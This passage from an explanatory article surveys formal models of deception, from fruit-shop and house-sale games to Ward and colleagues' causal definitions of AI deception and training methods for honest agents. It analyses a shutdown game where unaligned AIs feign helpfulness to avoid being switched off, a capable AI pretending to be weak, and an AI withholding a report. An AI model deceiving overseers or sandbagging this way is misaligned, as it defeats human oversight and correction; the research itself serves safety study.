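| 6.5 and 3.5 | Apple | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 and 3.5 | Orange | −0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Taking the orange first saves her 2 on the apple in both cases. When the fruits are equally far away, the ruse lowers her first-stage payoff by 4, so her total falls from 3 to 1. When the apple is further away, she would have gained little by taking it first, so the ruse lowers her first-stage payoff by only 1 and her total rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

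Misleading the seller is worthwhile only if the buyer gives up less in the first stage than she gains from the later price cut. Here she gives up 14 − 2d, where d is the number of steps to the apple, so misleading the seller is worthwhile once the apple is more than 6 steps away. Beyond 7 steps, the orange is the better first choice anyway, so she misleads the seller without giving anything up.

If she isn't sure that the seller will respond as predicted, she has to multiply the price cut by its probability. At 6.5 steps she is giving up 1 for a chance at 2, so the ruse is worthwhile if the seller falls for it more than half the time. She also has to subtract any punishment she expects if the seller catches her.

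### What buyers do when they can predict the seller

In the full game, the level −1 buyer treats the first and last stages as unrelated and takes whichever fruit is worth more to her after subtracting the length of the walk. The level 0 seller assumes that all buyers behave like this and infers a buyer's preferences from her choice, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If a buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller concludes that an apple is worth at least 8 to her and charges just under 8.

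The level 1 buyer works through the seller's calculation before choosing her first fruit, then picks the one with the higher total over both stages. In the last stage she behaves like the naive buyer, because the prices are already fixed. Alon and colleagues found three ways her first choice differs from the naive buyer's.

In the study, a buyer takes the apple whatever her tastes are when it is within about 2 steps. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and she values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If she walks to the orange, she gains 0.5, but the seller learns that an orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges 9. She gains another 0.5 when she buys one, for a total of 1. If she takes the apple, she loses 0.5, but the seller learns little, because almost anyone would take an apple that close. Suppose both prices stay at 5. She then buys the orange and gains 4.5,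 which brings her total to 4. She has sacrificed 1 for a price cut of 4. With these simplified prices, the most any buyer could sacrifice by taking an apple d steps away is 2d, and the price cut is 5 − d. The price cut is larger when d is less than about 1.7, so every buyer should take an apple that close, which is near the study's figure of about 2.

The second difference appears when the apple is far away. At 7 steps, a naive buyer favours the apple if she values it above 7, but a level 1 buyer favours it only above about 7.5. Level 1 buyers with values between these thresholds take the orange, and the seller offers them a cheaper apple later. A level 1 buyer who values the apple at 7.5 is indifferent between the two fruits. Taking the orange leaves her 2 × 0.5 = 1 worse off in the first stage, so by the break-even rule she must expect to gain 1 later.

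A similar shift occurs when both fruits are 5 steps away. A naive buyer who values apples at 6 would take the apple almost every time, but the level 1 buyer takes it only about half the time. She gives up 2 by taking the other fruit, so she must expect to gain 2 later. These shifts are modest. A buyer with a strong preference for a fruit that isn't too far away still goes straight to it, as in the first case in the table, because she would give up too much by pretending.

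### Faking a preference and hiding one

The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) applies this distinction to planning by machines. A poker player can show the false by faking confidence with a bad hand, or hide the true by keeping the same face with every hand. Telling these strategies apart in the fruit game requires measuring how much a choice reveals and how badly a seller misreads it.

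Mutual information measures how much the buyer's choice reveals about her tastes. It is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the choice reduces uncertainty about those tastes for an observer who knows how buyers of every type behave. It is zero if buyers with different tastes all make the same choice. Alon and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare what buyers do with what the seller assumes they do.

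An example shows why one measure isn't enough. Half of buyers prefer apples, half prefer oranges, and the seller assumes buyers choose their favourite nine times in ten.

| What buyers really do | Mutual information | Divergence from the seller's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Take their favourite nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Always take the apple | 0 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Take the other fruit nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 2.54 bits |

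Buyers in the second row hide their tastes, and those in the third row fake the opposite ones. Faking misleads the naive seller more, but a faked choice carries as much information as an honest one, so a seller who discovers the habit can reverse each choice to learn the buyer's real taste. Knowing the habit doesn't help against buyers who always take the apple, because their choice doesn't depend on their taste.

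In the study, a naive buyer's choice reveals most when the fruits are about equally far away. Without noise, the choice carries 1 bit of information when both are 5 steps away, because it splits the possible buyers in half. It carries only 0.47 bits when the apple is 1 step away, since nine buyers in ten would take it. Level 1 buyers' choices carry considerably less information, particularly when one fruit is close, and none if they all take the apple from 1 step away. Their behaviour diverges widely from what the level 0 seller assumes.

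Alon and colleagues describe the buyer who takes the nearby apple as trying to convince the seller that she prefers apples. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon's short summary of this research, also describes a buyer who "feigns interest" in the fruit she likes less. This description fits an individual buyer who prefers oranges. But when she takes an apple 1 step away, a naive seller learns only that it is worth more than 1 to her, which rules out very little. Most of her gain comes from avoiding the 9-step walk that would have shown she prefers oranges. Across all buyers, the ruse works more by hiding which fruit a buyer prefers than by convincing the seller that she prefers apples.

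### The sceptical seller and the cornered buyer

The level 2 seller expects the ruses of level 1 buyers. When the apple is very close, every level 1 buyer takes it, so the level 2 seller learns nothing from the choice and doesn't move the prices. As the distance to the apple grows, buyers lose more by pretending, and the seller learns more from their choice. The seller then raises the apple's price with the distance, but by less than the distance.

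The KL divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the buyer's choice measures this scepticism. Without noise, a level 0 seller's belief changes by 0.15 bits when a buyer takes an apple from 1 step away, and by 1 bit when the apple is 5 steps away. A level 2 seller's belief does not change in the first case. Alon and colleagues found that the level 2 seller's belief changes less than the level 0 seller's when the buyer takes the nearer fruit, as buyers usually do.

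The level 2 seller still learns from some choices. If a buyer passes up a nearby orange and walks to a distant apple, the seller takes this as very strong evidence that she likes apples, because a level 1 buyer with a milder taste for apples would have taken the orange. A sceptical seller can therefore draw a stronger conclusion than a naive one from a choice that would have required a large sacrifice to fake.

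The level 3 buyer plans around this level 2 seller but can manage only small ruses, mostly when the fruits are at similar distances, which is why Dayan calls her the "cornered hacker". Otherwise she has to behave much as a level 1 buyer would, or the sceptical seller would charge her a high price for the fruit she prefers. The level 2 seller's assumptions about her are much closer to the truth than the level 0 seller's assumptions about a level 1 buyer.

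The level 3 buyer's choices reveal slightly less than a level 1 buyer's at some distances, but she can't reduce the information much further. When the apple is between 3 and 7 steps away, the two buyers' mutual information tends to move in opposite directions. As the distance grows from 3 to 3.5 steps, for example, the level 1 buyer's choice reveals more and the level 3 buyer's reveals less. Alon and colleagues interpret this as the level 3 buyer hiding more at the distances where the level 2 seller has most reason to pay attention. This fits the model, but the differences are small. They only suggest that the pattern might be stronger in a less constrained game.

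The first step up in prediction therefore gave the buyer much more room to deceive than the next one did. In this game, one round of deception led to broad scepticism, which left a more sophisticated buyer with little to gain, whereas earlier work had suggested that deception should set off an arms race towards ever deeper reasoning. This is partly because the game has only two fruits, one observed choice and prices that must add up to 10. A buyer with more ways to act might find ruses that the seller's scepticism doesn't cover. The results also depend on the strict nesting of reasoning levels. In related work on an ultimatum game, players in the seller's position who reasoned at too high a level lost money by distrusting harmless behaviour.

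### Where the motive comes from

None of these buyers receives a reward for fooling the seller. In other work the designer adds one. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent called Alice, who knows the goal of a task, while a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, with no model of Bob, and maximises

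ordinary reward + β × mutual information between her goal and her behaviour

Alice gets more reward for making her goal obvious if β is positive, and for hiding it if β is negative. The designer chooses the sign based on whether Bob will be a friend or a competitor. In two simple games, Bob got more reward when Alice had trained with a positive β and less when she had trained with a negative one.

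The bonus and the derived motive coincide in a simple case where there are two goals and Bob earns a fixed reward for guessing the right one, because giving him less information about the goal is then the same as lowering his expected reward. In general they differ. An Alice with a negative β gives up reward to hide her goal even in an empty room, where her actions can't affect anyone's beliefs. The level 1 buyer in the fruit shop, by contrast, would have no reason to hide anything if the seller couldn't see her first choice, and she stops pretending when what she gives up by doing so exceeds the discount.

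The motive to mislead in the fruit game comes partly from its rules, which make the buyer's loss on the price the seller's gain. Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind produces deception only when the agents' payoffs conflict. Their study shows that these two conditions are enough. The level −1 and level 1 buyers have identical payoffs, but only the level 1 buyer, who can predict the seller, misleads.

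Some evidence from outside simulations points to a similar link. Alon and colleagues cite an experiment in which honest young children began to deceive constantly after researchers taught them theory-of-mind skills. Two meta-analyses also found that children with better theory of mind lie more. The experiment is stronger evidence, because the correlation might arise simply from both abilities improving with age. Scrub jays that know they are being watched use ruses to protect their stored food, but only if they have previously stolen from other birds. Their experience of stealing may help them predict what a thief will do, although they could also have learned a useful habit without representing what the other bird believes.

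### The same chain with shared goals

If two agents want the same outcome, a bad choice by one hurts both, so an agent that predicts how the other's beliefs will change has a motive to reveal information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward, although only the human knows what that reward depends on.

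In one example, a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

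The human makes the same calculation as the buyer, with the same break-even rule, but with the opposite effect on the observer. The human takes the less rewarding option because of what the robot will infer from it, and the robot ends up with a more accurate belief. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At either end of that range, the reward given up and the later gain are both about 0.11. A human who ignored the robot's inference would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

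Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning which parts of a grid its user valued. A demonstrator who only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In the same example, a demonstrator who planned for what the robot would infer visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the second kind of demonstration taught the robot more on all three measures. When the robot treated the human's behaviour as unrelated to her preferences, it learned nothing, because her behaviour could not change its beliefs about them.

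*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger versions of the problem and found the same kind of teaching. The robot interprets the human's behaviour as teaching and earns more for her as a result. Teaching can also help when the robot takes her behaviour at face value. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, whenever the two share a payoff, this pair does better than a human who doesn't teach and a robot that expects her to. A naive observer like the level 0 seller, whom a buyer can exploit, is therefore a good partner for someone with the same goals.

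Alon and colleagues say that an agent has no incentive to hide or falsify information when it shares a goal with its target. This holds if the target makes good use of accurate beliefs, because knowing more can then only help. Otherwise, the agent may have a reason to deceive. Suppose two friends both want to be at a restaurant by 7:30, but one always arrives fifteen minutes after the time he is told. The other can get him there on time by telling him 7:15.

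## A formal test for an incentive to deceive

Working out the house buyer's motive required numbers for the seller's belief before and after the viewing. Such numbers may not be available for a trained neural network, or even for an ordinary seller. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) avoid this problem by looking only at behaviour. They ask whether the target would act differently if it could see the fact in question.

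### The shutdown game

The test represents a game as a multi-agent influence diagram, in which circles are chance events, squares are decisions and diamonds are payoffs. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the item at the arrow's start affects that event or payoff. An agent sees something before making a decision only if an arrow runs from it to that decision's square. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe.

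In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1). The AI knows which it is. It either helps (D_S = 1) or refuses (D_S = −1). The human sees what the AI does but not V, and then keeps it running (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (D_T = −1). The payoffs are

AI: V·D_S + 10·D_T

human: V·D_T

The AI gains 1 by acting on its own preferences and loses 1 by acting against them. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human wants to keep aligned AIs running and shut down the others.

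If only aligned AIs helped, the human's best reply would be to shut down every AI that refused, so an unaligned AI would do better by helping.

| AI | Action | Human's reply | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Helps | Keeps it running | 11 | 1 |
| Unaligned | Helps | Keeps it running | 9 | −1 |
| Unaligned | Refuses | Shuts it down | −9 | 1 |

Both types therefore help, and the human keeps every AI running. This is an equilibrium because a helpful AI is equally likely to be either type, so the human's expected payoff is 0 whatever she does with it.

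### Three incentives

The diagram of this game has no arrow from V to the human's decision. The test is to add one and see what changes. It uses three definitions, each building on the one before.

At a given equilibrium, the AI has an incentive to *influence* the human's decision if some other policy would lower the AI's payoff with the human's policy held fixed, and every best response the human could make to that other policy would lead to a different decision. In the shutdown game, honesty is such a policy. It would lower an unaligned AI's payoff by 18, and the human's best response would be to shut down half of all AIs instead of none.

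The AI has an incentive to *signal* V if it has an incentive to influence the human's decision, but would have none at any equilibrium if the human could see V. A human who can see V keeps the aligned AIs and shuts down the rest, whatever they do, so the AI's behaviour matters only because she can't see V. Ward and colleagues intend "signal" to also cover an incentive not to pass on information, which applies here because both types behave identically and the human learns nothing about V.

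The AI has an incentive to *deceive* the human about V if it has an incentive to signal V and the human acts differently from how she would if she saw V while the AI's policy stayed the same. In the shutdown example, she would shut down half of all AIs if she saw V under that policy. At the equilibrium she shuts down none, so the AI has an incentive to deceive her.

None of these definitions mentions a belief. The human's beliefs still matter, but only through her best reply.

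### What the definitions imply

Under this test, an agent cannot have an incentive to deceive a target about a variable V that the target already sees. The arrow from V is already there, so adding it changes nothing, and the agent would have to both have and lack an incentive to influence the target in the same game.

Ward and colleagues call a policy truthful about V if the target acts as though it had seen V, whatever best replies the other players choose. A deceiver whose equilibrium policy is truthful has no incentive to deceive, because the target already behaves as it would if it could see V. In a two-player game, if a deceiver has an incentive to signal V and its policy isn't truthful, it has an incentive to deceive. Silence, vagueness and behaving the same way regardless of the facts therefore all count as deception in such a game. With three or more players, a deceiver whose policy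 isn't truthful may still have no incentive to deceive, because the policy might hide the truth under some replies the others could have made but reveal it under the replies they actually make.

Ward and colleagues also prove that the target does best when the deceiver is truthful, as long as the deceiver's action affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision. A target who sees V can always ignore it, so seeing it cannot hurt her if everyone else's policies stay the same. A truthful policy leads her to act as though she had seen it. In the shutdown game, the human's average payoff is 0 at the equilibrium and would be 1 if the AI were honest.

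The condition matters because without it the human could benefit from the pretence. In the shutdown game, she gets nothing from the help itself. Suppose she also gained 3 whenever an AI helped her. At the equilibrium every AI helps, so she would average 3. If AIs were honest, only half would help, and she would average 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The result also assumes that the target makes the best use of what she knows, unlike the friend who always arrives fifteen minutes late.

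### When most AIs are unaligned

Ward and colleagues solve the game only for even odds that the AI is aligned. Suppose instead that one AI in four is aligned. If every AI helped, a helpful AI would have a 75% chance of being unaligned, and the human would shut it down. An unaligned AI would then prefer to refuse. But if every unaligned AI refused, the human would trust any AI that helped, and unaligned AIs would start helping again.

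The only equilibrium is a mixture. Aligned AIs always help, and unaligned ones help one time in three. Out of twelve AIs, three are aligned and help, and three of the nine unaligned ones help too, so a helpful AI is again equally likely to be of either type. The human is then willing to choose at random. She keeps a helpful AI running one time in ten, because at that rate an unaligned AI earns the same from both actions:

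−1 + 10 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −9 if it helps, and 1 − 10 = −9 if it refuses

An unaligned AI gained 18 by pretending at even odds, but it gains nothing here. The aligned AI loses the most, earning −7 instead of the 11 it would get if the human could recognise it. The human averages 0.5, the same as she would get by shutting down every AI without looking.

By the formal test, however, the AI still has an incentive to deceive. Honesty no longer lowers the AI's payoff, but the first definition only requires that some policy would lower it and change the human's decision. Both happen under a perverse policy in which aligned AIs refuse and unaligned ones help. The other conditions still hold because the human would act differently if she could see V. The test therefore shows that the AI's behaviour matters and that it leaves the human acting without the truth. It does not show whether the AI earns more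 than it would by being honest, which requires comparing the two payoffs directly.

### Side effects and withheld reports

In another of the paper's examples, an AI also meets the definition without gaining anything by deceiving. The AI watches a vault that is equally likely to contain a diamond or not. It can tell a human whether the diamond is there, or describe the contents in coordinates too precise for her to understand. Its designers reward it with 1 for the coordinates and 0 for the plain statement. The human then guesses whether the diamond is there and gets 1 if she is right. The AI gives the coordinates at every equilibrium, so she learns nothing and is right half the time.

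By the test, this AI has an incentive to deceive. A plain statement would have lowered its reward and changed the human's guess, and the AI would have no influence over a human who could see into the vault. Yet the AI gets the same reward whatever she guesses, so by the derivation in the previous section it has no motive to mislead her. If the AI foresees her confusion, it does deceive her, but only as a side effect of earning its reward.

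Some other definitions exclude this case. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Deception*, require the target's action to benefit the deceiver, actually or potentially. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) reserves the term "purposeful deception" for behaviour that improves the deceiver's equilibrium result by changing the target's beliefs and actions. In one of its games, a defender guards two assets and randomises so that an approaching attacker sees a 53% chance that one asset is the better one to attack and a 47% chance that the other is. At those odds the attacker expects the same payoff from both, and the defender does best by keeping the attacker undecided.

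In a third example from Ward and colleagues, the AI doesn't know the fact it conceals. It controls whether an intelligence report reaches a human commander, but hasn't read the report. The commander wants to launch missiles if the report warns of an incoming attack and not otherwise. The AI gets 1 if she doesn't launch and −1 if she does.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the report warns of an attack. Without the report, she would launch for certain and the AI would earn −1. With it, she launches only 70% of the time and the AI averages −0.4, so the AI delivers the report and has no incentive to deceive her. If the chance of a warning is only 20%, she won't launch unless she sees a warning. The AI then earns 1 by withholding the report and averages 0.6 by delivering it, so it withholds the report. By the test, the AI now has an incentive to deceive her, although it has told her nothing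 and couldn't have lied about the report's contents.

Ward and colleagues call the breadth of their definition both a strength and a weakness. Showing that a system has no incentive to deceive even in this broad sense gives strong assurance. The breadth seems right for a safety check, since the commander needs the warning whether or not the AI has read it. A broad definition is less useful for explaining why a system misleads people. The designers of the vault AI could fix the problem by rewarding plain statements, but an AI trying to avoid shutdown would still have a reason to mislead.

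### Adding belief and intention

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli later gave a narrower definition in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023) and, with Tom Everitt, in the longer *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). It formalises a version of the traditional philosophical definition, so it brings back belief and intention, but it defines both by how an agent behaves.

- An agent **believes** a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
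- An agent **intends** to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting. Had the effect been certain anyway, the agent would have done something else.
- A deceiver **deceives** a target about a statement if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement, the statement is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

Their example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. A strong army prefers to defend and a weak one prefers to retreat. The army gets 1 for taking the action it prefers and 2 for not being attacked. The enemy sees the army's action and wants to attack only if the army is weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army then earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating.

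The enemy never attacks. It would do the same if it knew the army was strong, but would attack if it knew the army was weak. It therefore believes that the army is strong, which is false one time in ten. The weak army defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and earn 3 if the enemy were certain not to attack. The weak army doesn't itself believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. All the conditions hold, so a weak army deceives the enemy.

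The requirement of intention excludes some accidents. If one submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message, the sender has misled the receiver without deceiving it. A tennis umpire who sincerely but wrongly calls a ball in doesn't deceive the player either. The vault AI no longer counts as a deceiver, because it would give the same coordinates whatever the human was going to guess. The case of the withheld report is less clear. The AI withholds the report to prevent a launch, and a commander who doesn't launch acts as though no attack were coming. If an attack is coming, withholding the report still seems to meet every condition, even though the AI doesn't know about the attack.

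Defining belief by behaviour can overstate a person's confidence. In the shutdown game at even odds, the human keeps every AI running, so by this definition she believes that each one is aligned, although she thinks the chance is only 50%. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure.

The 2023 definition of intention also needed repair. It draws on earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it influences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommendation algorithm that earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make the user fall asleep. The older definition would imply that the algorithm intends this outcome but not the ordinary viewing that it brings about with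 addictive videos. Under the 2024 definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance intends to get the money. He doesn't intend to destroy the neighbour's car parked nearby, even if he knew it would burn, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

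They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from its decision, through that outcome, to its payoff. The vault AI's diagram has no arrow from the human's guess to the AI's payoff, so the AI cannot intend to change her guess.

An observer can also test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the 2024 paper, a user tells the language model GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. When he adds that one is on its way, GPT-4 answers the question about aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get him an ambulance.

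The method can mislead when an outcome is fixed by mentioning it in the prompt, because the mention also gives the model new information. For example, GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the extra sentence made clear what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test would imply that it had intended to teach him.

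### Training agents not to deceive

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used the belief-and-intention definition to train honest agents in two toy games. Without any safeguard, an agent in the war game learned to defend regardless of its type.

One safeguard removes the arrow from the deceiver's decision to the target's during training, so that the agent learns as if it couldn't affect the target. This works in the war game, where a weak army retreats because retreating is worth 1 and it sees no gain from defending. In the other game, the agent knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to a target who has to guess it. The agent usually earns a reward when the target is right, but one time in ten it earns more if the target makes a particular mistake. Its reward depends entirely on the target's guess, so an agent trained without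 influence over that guess learned nothing.

The other safeguard, called shielding, checks each new policy against the definition in every possible situation and rejects it if it deceives in any of them. It produced the best honest policy in both games. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, the target's policy never changes, and checking every situation may be impossible in larger problems. Shielding also has to start from a policy already known to be safe. The guessing game shows why it helps to separate deception from influence, because preventing an agent from influencing others would also prevent it from informing them.

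### Reading the diagram without the payoffs

Anyone applying the 2022 test has to know the payoffs and find an equilibrium. An older method needs only the arrows. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identified four patterns of paths in an influence diagram, each corresponding to a reason why an agent might care what it does. In the house sale they would look like this:

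| Pattern | How the buyer's choice affects her payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Without going through anyone else's decision | She goes to the viewing to inspect the roof |
| Manipulation | By changing what the seller's options are worth to the seller | She offers a bonus for a quick sale |
| Signalling | By conveying something she knows | She shrugs at the kitchen |
| Revealing-denying | By controlling what the seller can find out | She decides whether the seller gets a survey she hasn't read |

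Pfeffer and Gal proved that if none of the patterns is present, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The proof assumes that agents ignore information that makes no difference to them, and every game has at least one equilibrium in which they do. Conversely, if a pattern is present, some set of payoffs and probabilities would give the agent such a reason. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) gives an algorithm that finds the patterns in polynomial time, whereas computing an equilibrium can be very hard.

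*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) applies the idea to an intelligence agency that may contain two traitors. Agents whose position gives them a signalling, manipulation or revealing-denying pattern deserve more suspicion, and the paths also show which information they would have a reason to falsify. The agency can work out both without knowing exactly what the traitors want.

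The patterns cannot distinguish honest signals from misleading ones. If staying on were worth 0.5 to the AI in the shutdown game instead of 10, an unaligned AI would get 0.5 by refusing and −0.5 by helping. It would refuse, and the human would learn the truth, but the diagram and its signalling pattern would not change. The patterns are therefore best used as a quick screen for where deception is possible, before solving the game.

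### Which equilibrium, and whose game

The 2022 test applies to one equilibrium at a time, and different equilibria of the same game can give opposite answers. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, describe a game in which one player sees a card marked high, medium or low and tells another player what it is, truthfully or not. The listener wins $30 by guessing the card. The speaker gets $10, $5 or $1 if the listener guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card really is. (A third player in the original doesn't matter here.)

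At one equilibrium, the speaker always says "high" and the listener always believes it. The listener loses nothing, since the message carries no information and any guess is right a third of the time. Honesty would change the listener's guess and lower the speaker's payoff, so by the test the speaker has an incentive to deceive. At another equilibrium, the listener ignores the message and guesses at random. Every message then earns the speaker the same payoff, so no policy lowers it and the speaker has no incentive to influence the listener. The payoff rules are the same in both cases, and the incentive differs only because the listener responds to messages differently.

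The shutdown game has several equilibria too. When an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, the human is indifferent between keeping a helpful AI running and shutting it down. She could keep it running with any probability from 0.1 to 1 and every AI would still help, so an unaligned AI could earn anything from −9 to 9. The result of 9 depends on how she breaks the tie, but there is no tie if slightly more than half of AIs are aligned.

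There is also an equilibrium in which every AI refuses to help, because the human would shut down any that did. The unaligned AIs behave naturally, and the aligned ones pretend to be unaligned. Ward and colleagues suggest excluding implausible equilibria with stricter concepts such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium wouldn't exclude this one, because no AI helps in this equilibrium and the concept therefore lets the human believe anything about an AI that does. A better reason to reject it is that an unaligned AI already gets 11 by refusing and could get at most 9 by helping, so a human who thought this through would conclude that any AI that helped must be aligned.

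Standard influence diagrams also assume that everyone knows which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the diagrams to agents who are wrong about this. In its example, a human can already see how capable an AI is and is checking whether it reports its abilities honestly. The AI thinks that she can't see its abilities and that she will deploy it only if they seem low. A highly capable AI therefore pretends to be weak, and she doesn't deploy it. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI thinks it is playing.

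In the real game, she can see the AI's abilities, so the AI has no incentive to deceive her about them, but it tries to anyway. The test detects the incentive only in the game as the AI understands it, so anyone using the test to predict an AI's behaviour has to know what game the AI thinks it is in. This requires some of the guesswork about beliefs that the test was meant to avoid.

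## When the target expects to be deceived

In the fruit shop, buyers profit because the level 0 seller is wrong about how they behave. In equilibrium, the target knows how often each type of buyer uses each ruse. A deceiver can still mislead such a target and gain from it, but cannot move the target's beliefs away from the truth on average.

### The limit on misleading a well-informed target

A house seller starts out 40% sure that a buyer is keen, and knows that 90% of keen buyers ask for a second viewing, compared with 30% of lukewarm ones. A keen buyer who doesn't ask misleads the seller badly, because the seller's belief that she is keen falls to 9%. But the 90% who do ask raise that belief to 67%, so the seller's average belief about a keen buyer is 0.9 × 67% + 0.1 × 9%, or about 61%.

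Keen buyers can't fix this by staying away more often. If nine in ten of them stayed away, and the seller knew it, keen buyers would be more likely to stay away than lukewarm ones. The seller's belief that a buyer is keen would then rise to 46% when she stayed away and fall to 18% when she asked for a viewing. Averaged over keen buyers, it would be 43%, still above 40%.

The average can never fall below the starting point. Let p be the prior probability of the true state, P(m) the overall probability of message m, and q(m) the target's belief in the true state after m. By Bayes' rule, the deceiver sends m in the true state with probability P(m)·q(m)/p. Two results follow:

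Σ P(m)·q(m) = p

Σ [P(m)·q(m)/p]·q(m) = Σ P(m)·q(m)² / p ≥ p

The first line averages the belief over every message from every type. This average equals the prior p because the probabilities P(m)·q(m)/p sum to one. The second line averages only over the messages the deceiver sends in the true state. The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, since the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average, which here is p². The two sides are equal only if every message leaves the belief at p. A deceiver who wants to minimize the target's average belief in the truth can therefore do no better than to convey nothing.

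Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the second result differently. They asked many economists and statisticians about it and found nobody who already knew it, though nobody was surprised by it. A closely related theorem appears in a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing.

Their example shows that an average can be a weak guarantee. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die shows a five 20% of the time, and a fair one shows a five one time in six. If the die is loaded, there is an 80% chance that her first throw shows something else, which lowers her belief to 9.6%. A five raises it to 11.8%. Her belief therefore rises on average to 10.06% when the die is loaded, even though four out of five throws mislead her.

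Large errors must be rarer than that. Among all the cases in which a well-informed target gives a state a 1% chance, the state is true 1% of the time. If the state is true in half of all cases, the target can give it a 1% chance in at most 2% of the cases where it is true. Francetich and Kreps use logarithms to derive a different bound, which gives a looser limit of 15% for the same numbers.

The limit assumes that the target's prior is correct. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider two people who start from different priors. Roughly, each expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior, on average. A deceiver who knows the truth is an extreme case. She is certain of it, so she must expect any informative behaviour to pull the target towards it.

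### Who pays for the deception

The limit applies to beliefs, but deceivers usually care about what the target does. In the house sale, each percentage point of belief that the buyer is keen adds about 172 to the price. The seller's average belief over all buyers is always 40%, so the average price is fixed too. Suppose every buyer behaves identically and the seller learns nothing. Each keen buyer then pays about 10,300 less than she would if the seller could recognise her, and each lukewarm buyer pays about 6,900 more. With 40 keen buyers and 60 lukewarm ones, the seller collects the same total, and the keen buyers' gain comes entirely from the lukewarm buyers. Buyers as a group lose from any inspections they skip to keep up the act.

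A deceiver can gain on average over all types only if the target's response isn't proportional to its belief. Many targets instead choose between two actions, as when a card player calls or folds or a judge convicts or acquits.

### A biased adviser

The house buyer could not get her discount just by saying she isn't keen. Every buyer wants a low price, so every buyer would say it, and the seller would learn nothing from it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general rule that, ties aside, cheap talk cannot change what the target does if all types of sender rank the target's responses in the same order.

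Talk can be informative when interests partly coincide. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the standard model, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains with an adviser and a decision-maker such as a president. Say they are discussing military spending. The adviser knows the right level, t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The president doesn't know t. He hears a message and picks a level, y. Their losses are

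president: (y − t)²

adviser: (y − t − b)²

where b is the adviser's bias. Both want to spend more when t is higher, but the adviser always wants b more than the president does. Suppose that b is 0.1 and that the president knows this.

Full honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the president believed whatever number he heard, an adviser who knew that t was 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the spending she wanted. If he subtracted 0.1 from every report, she would add another 0.1.

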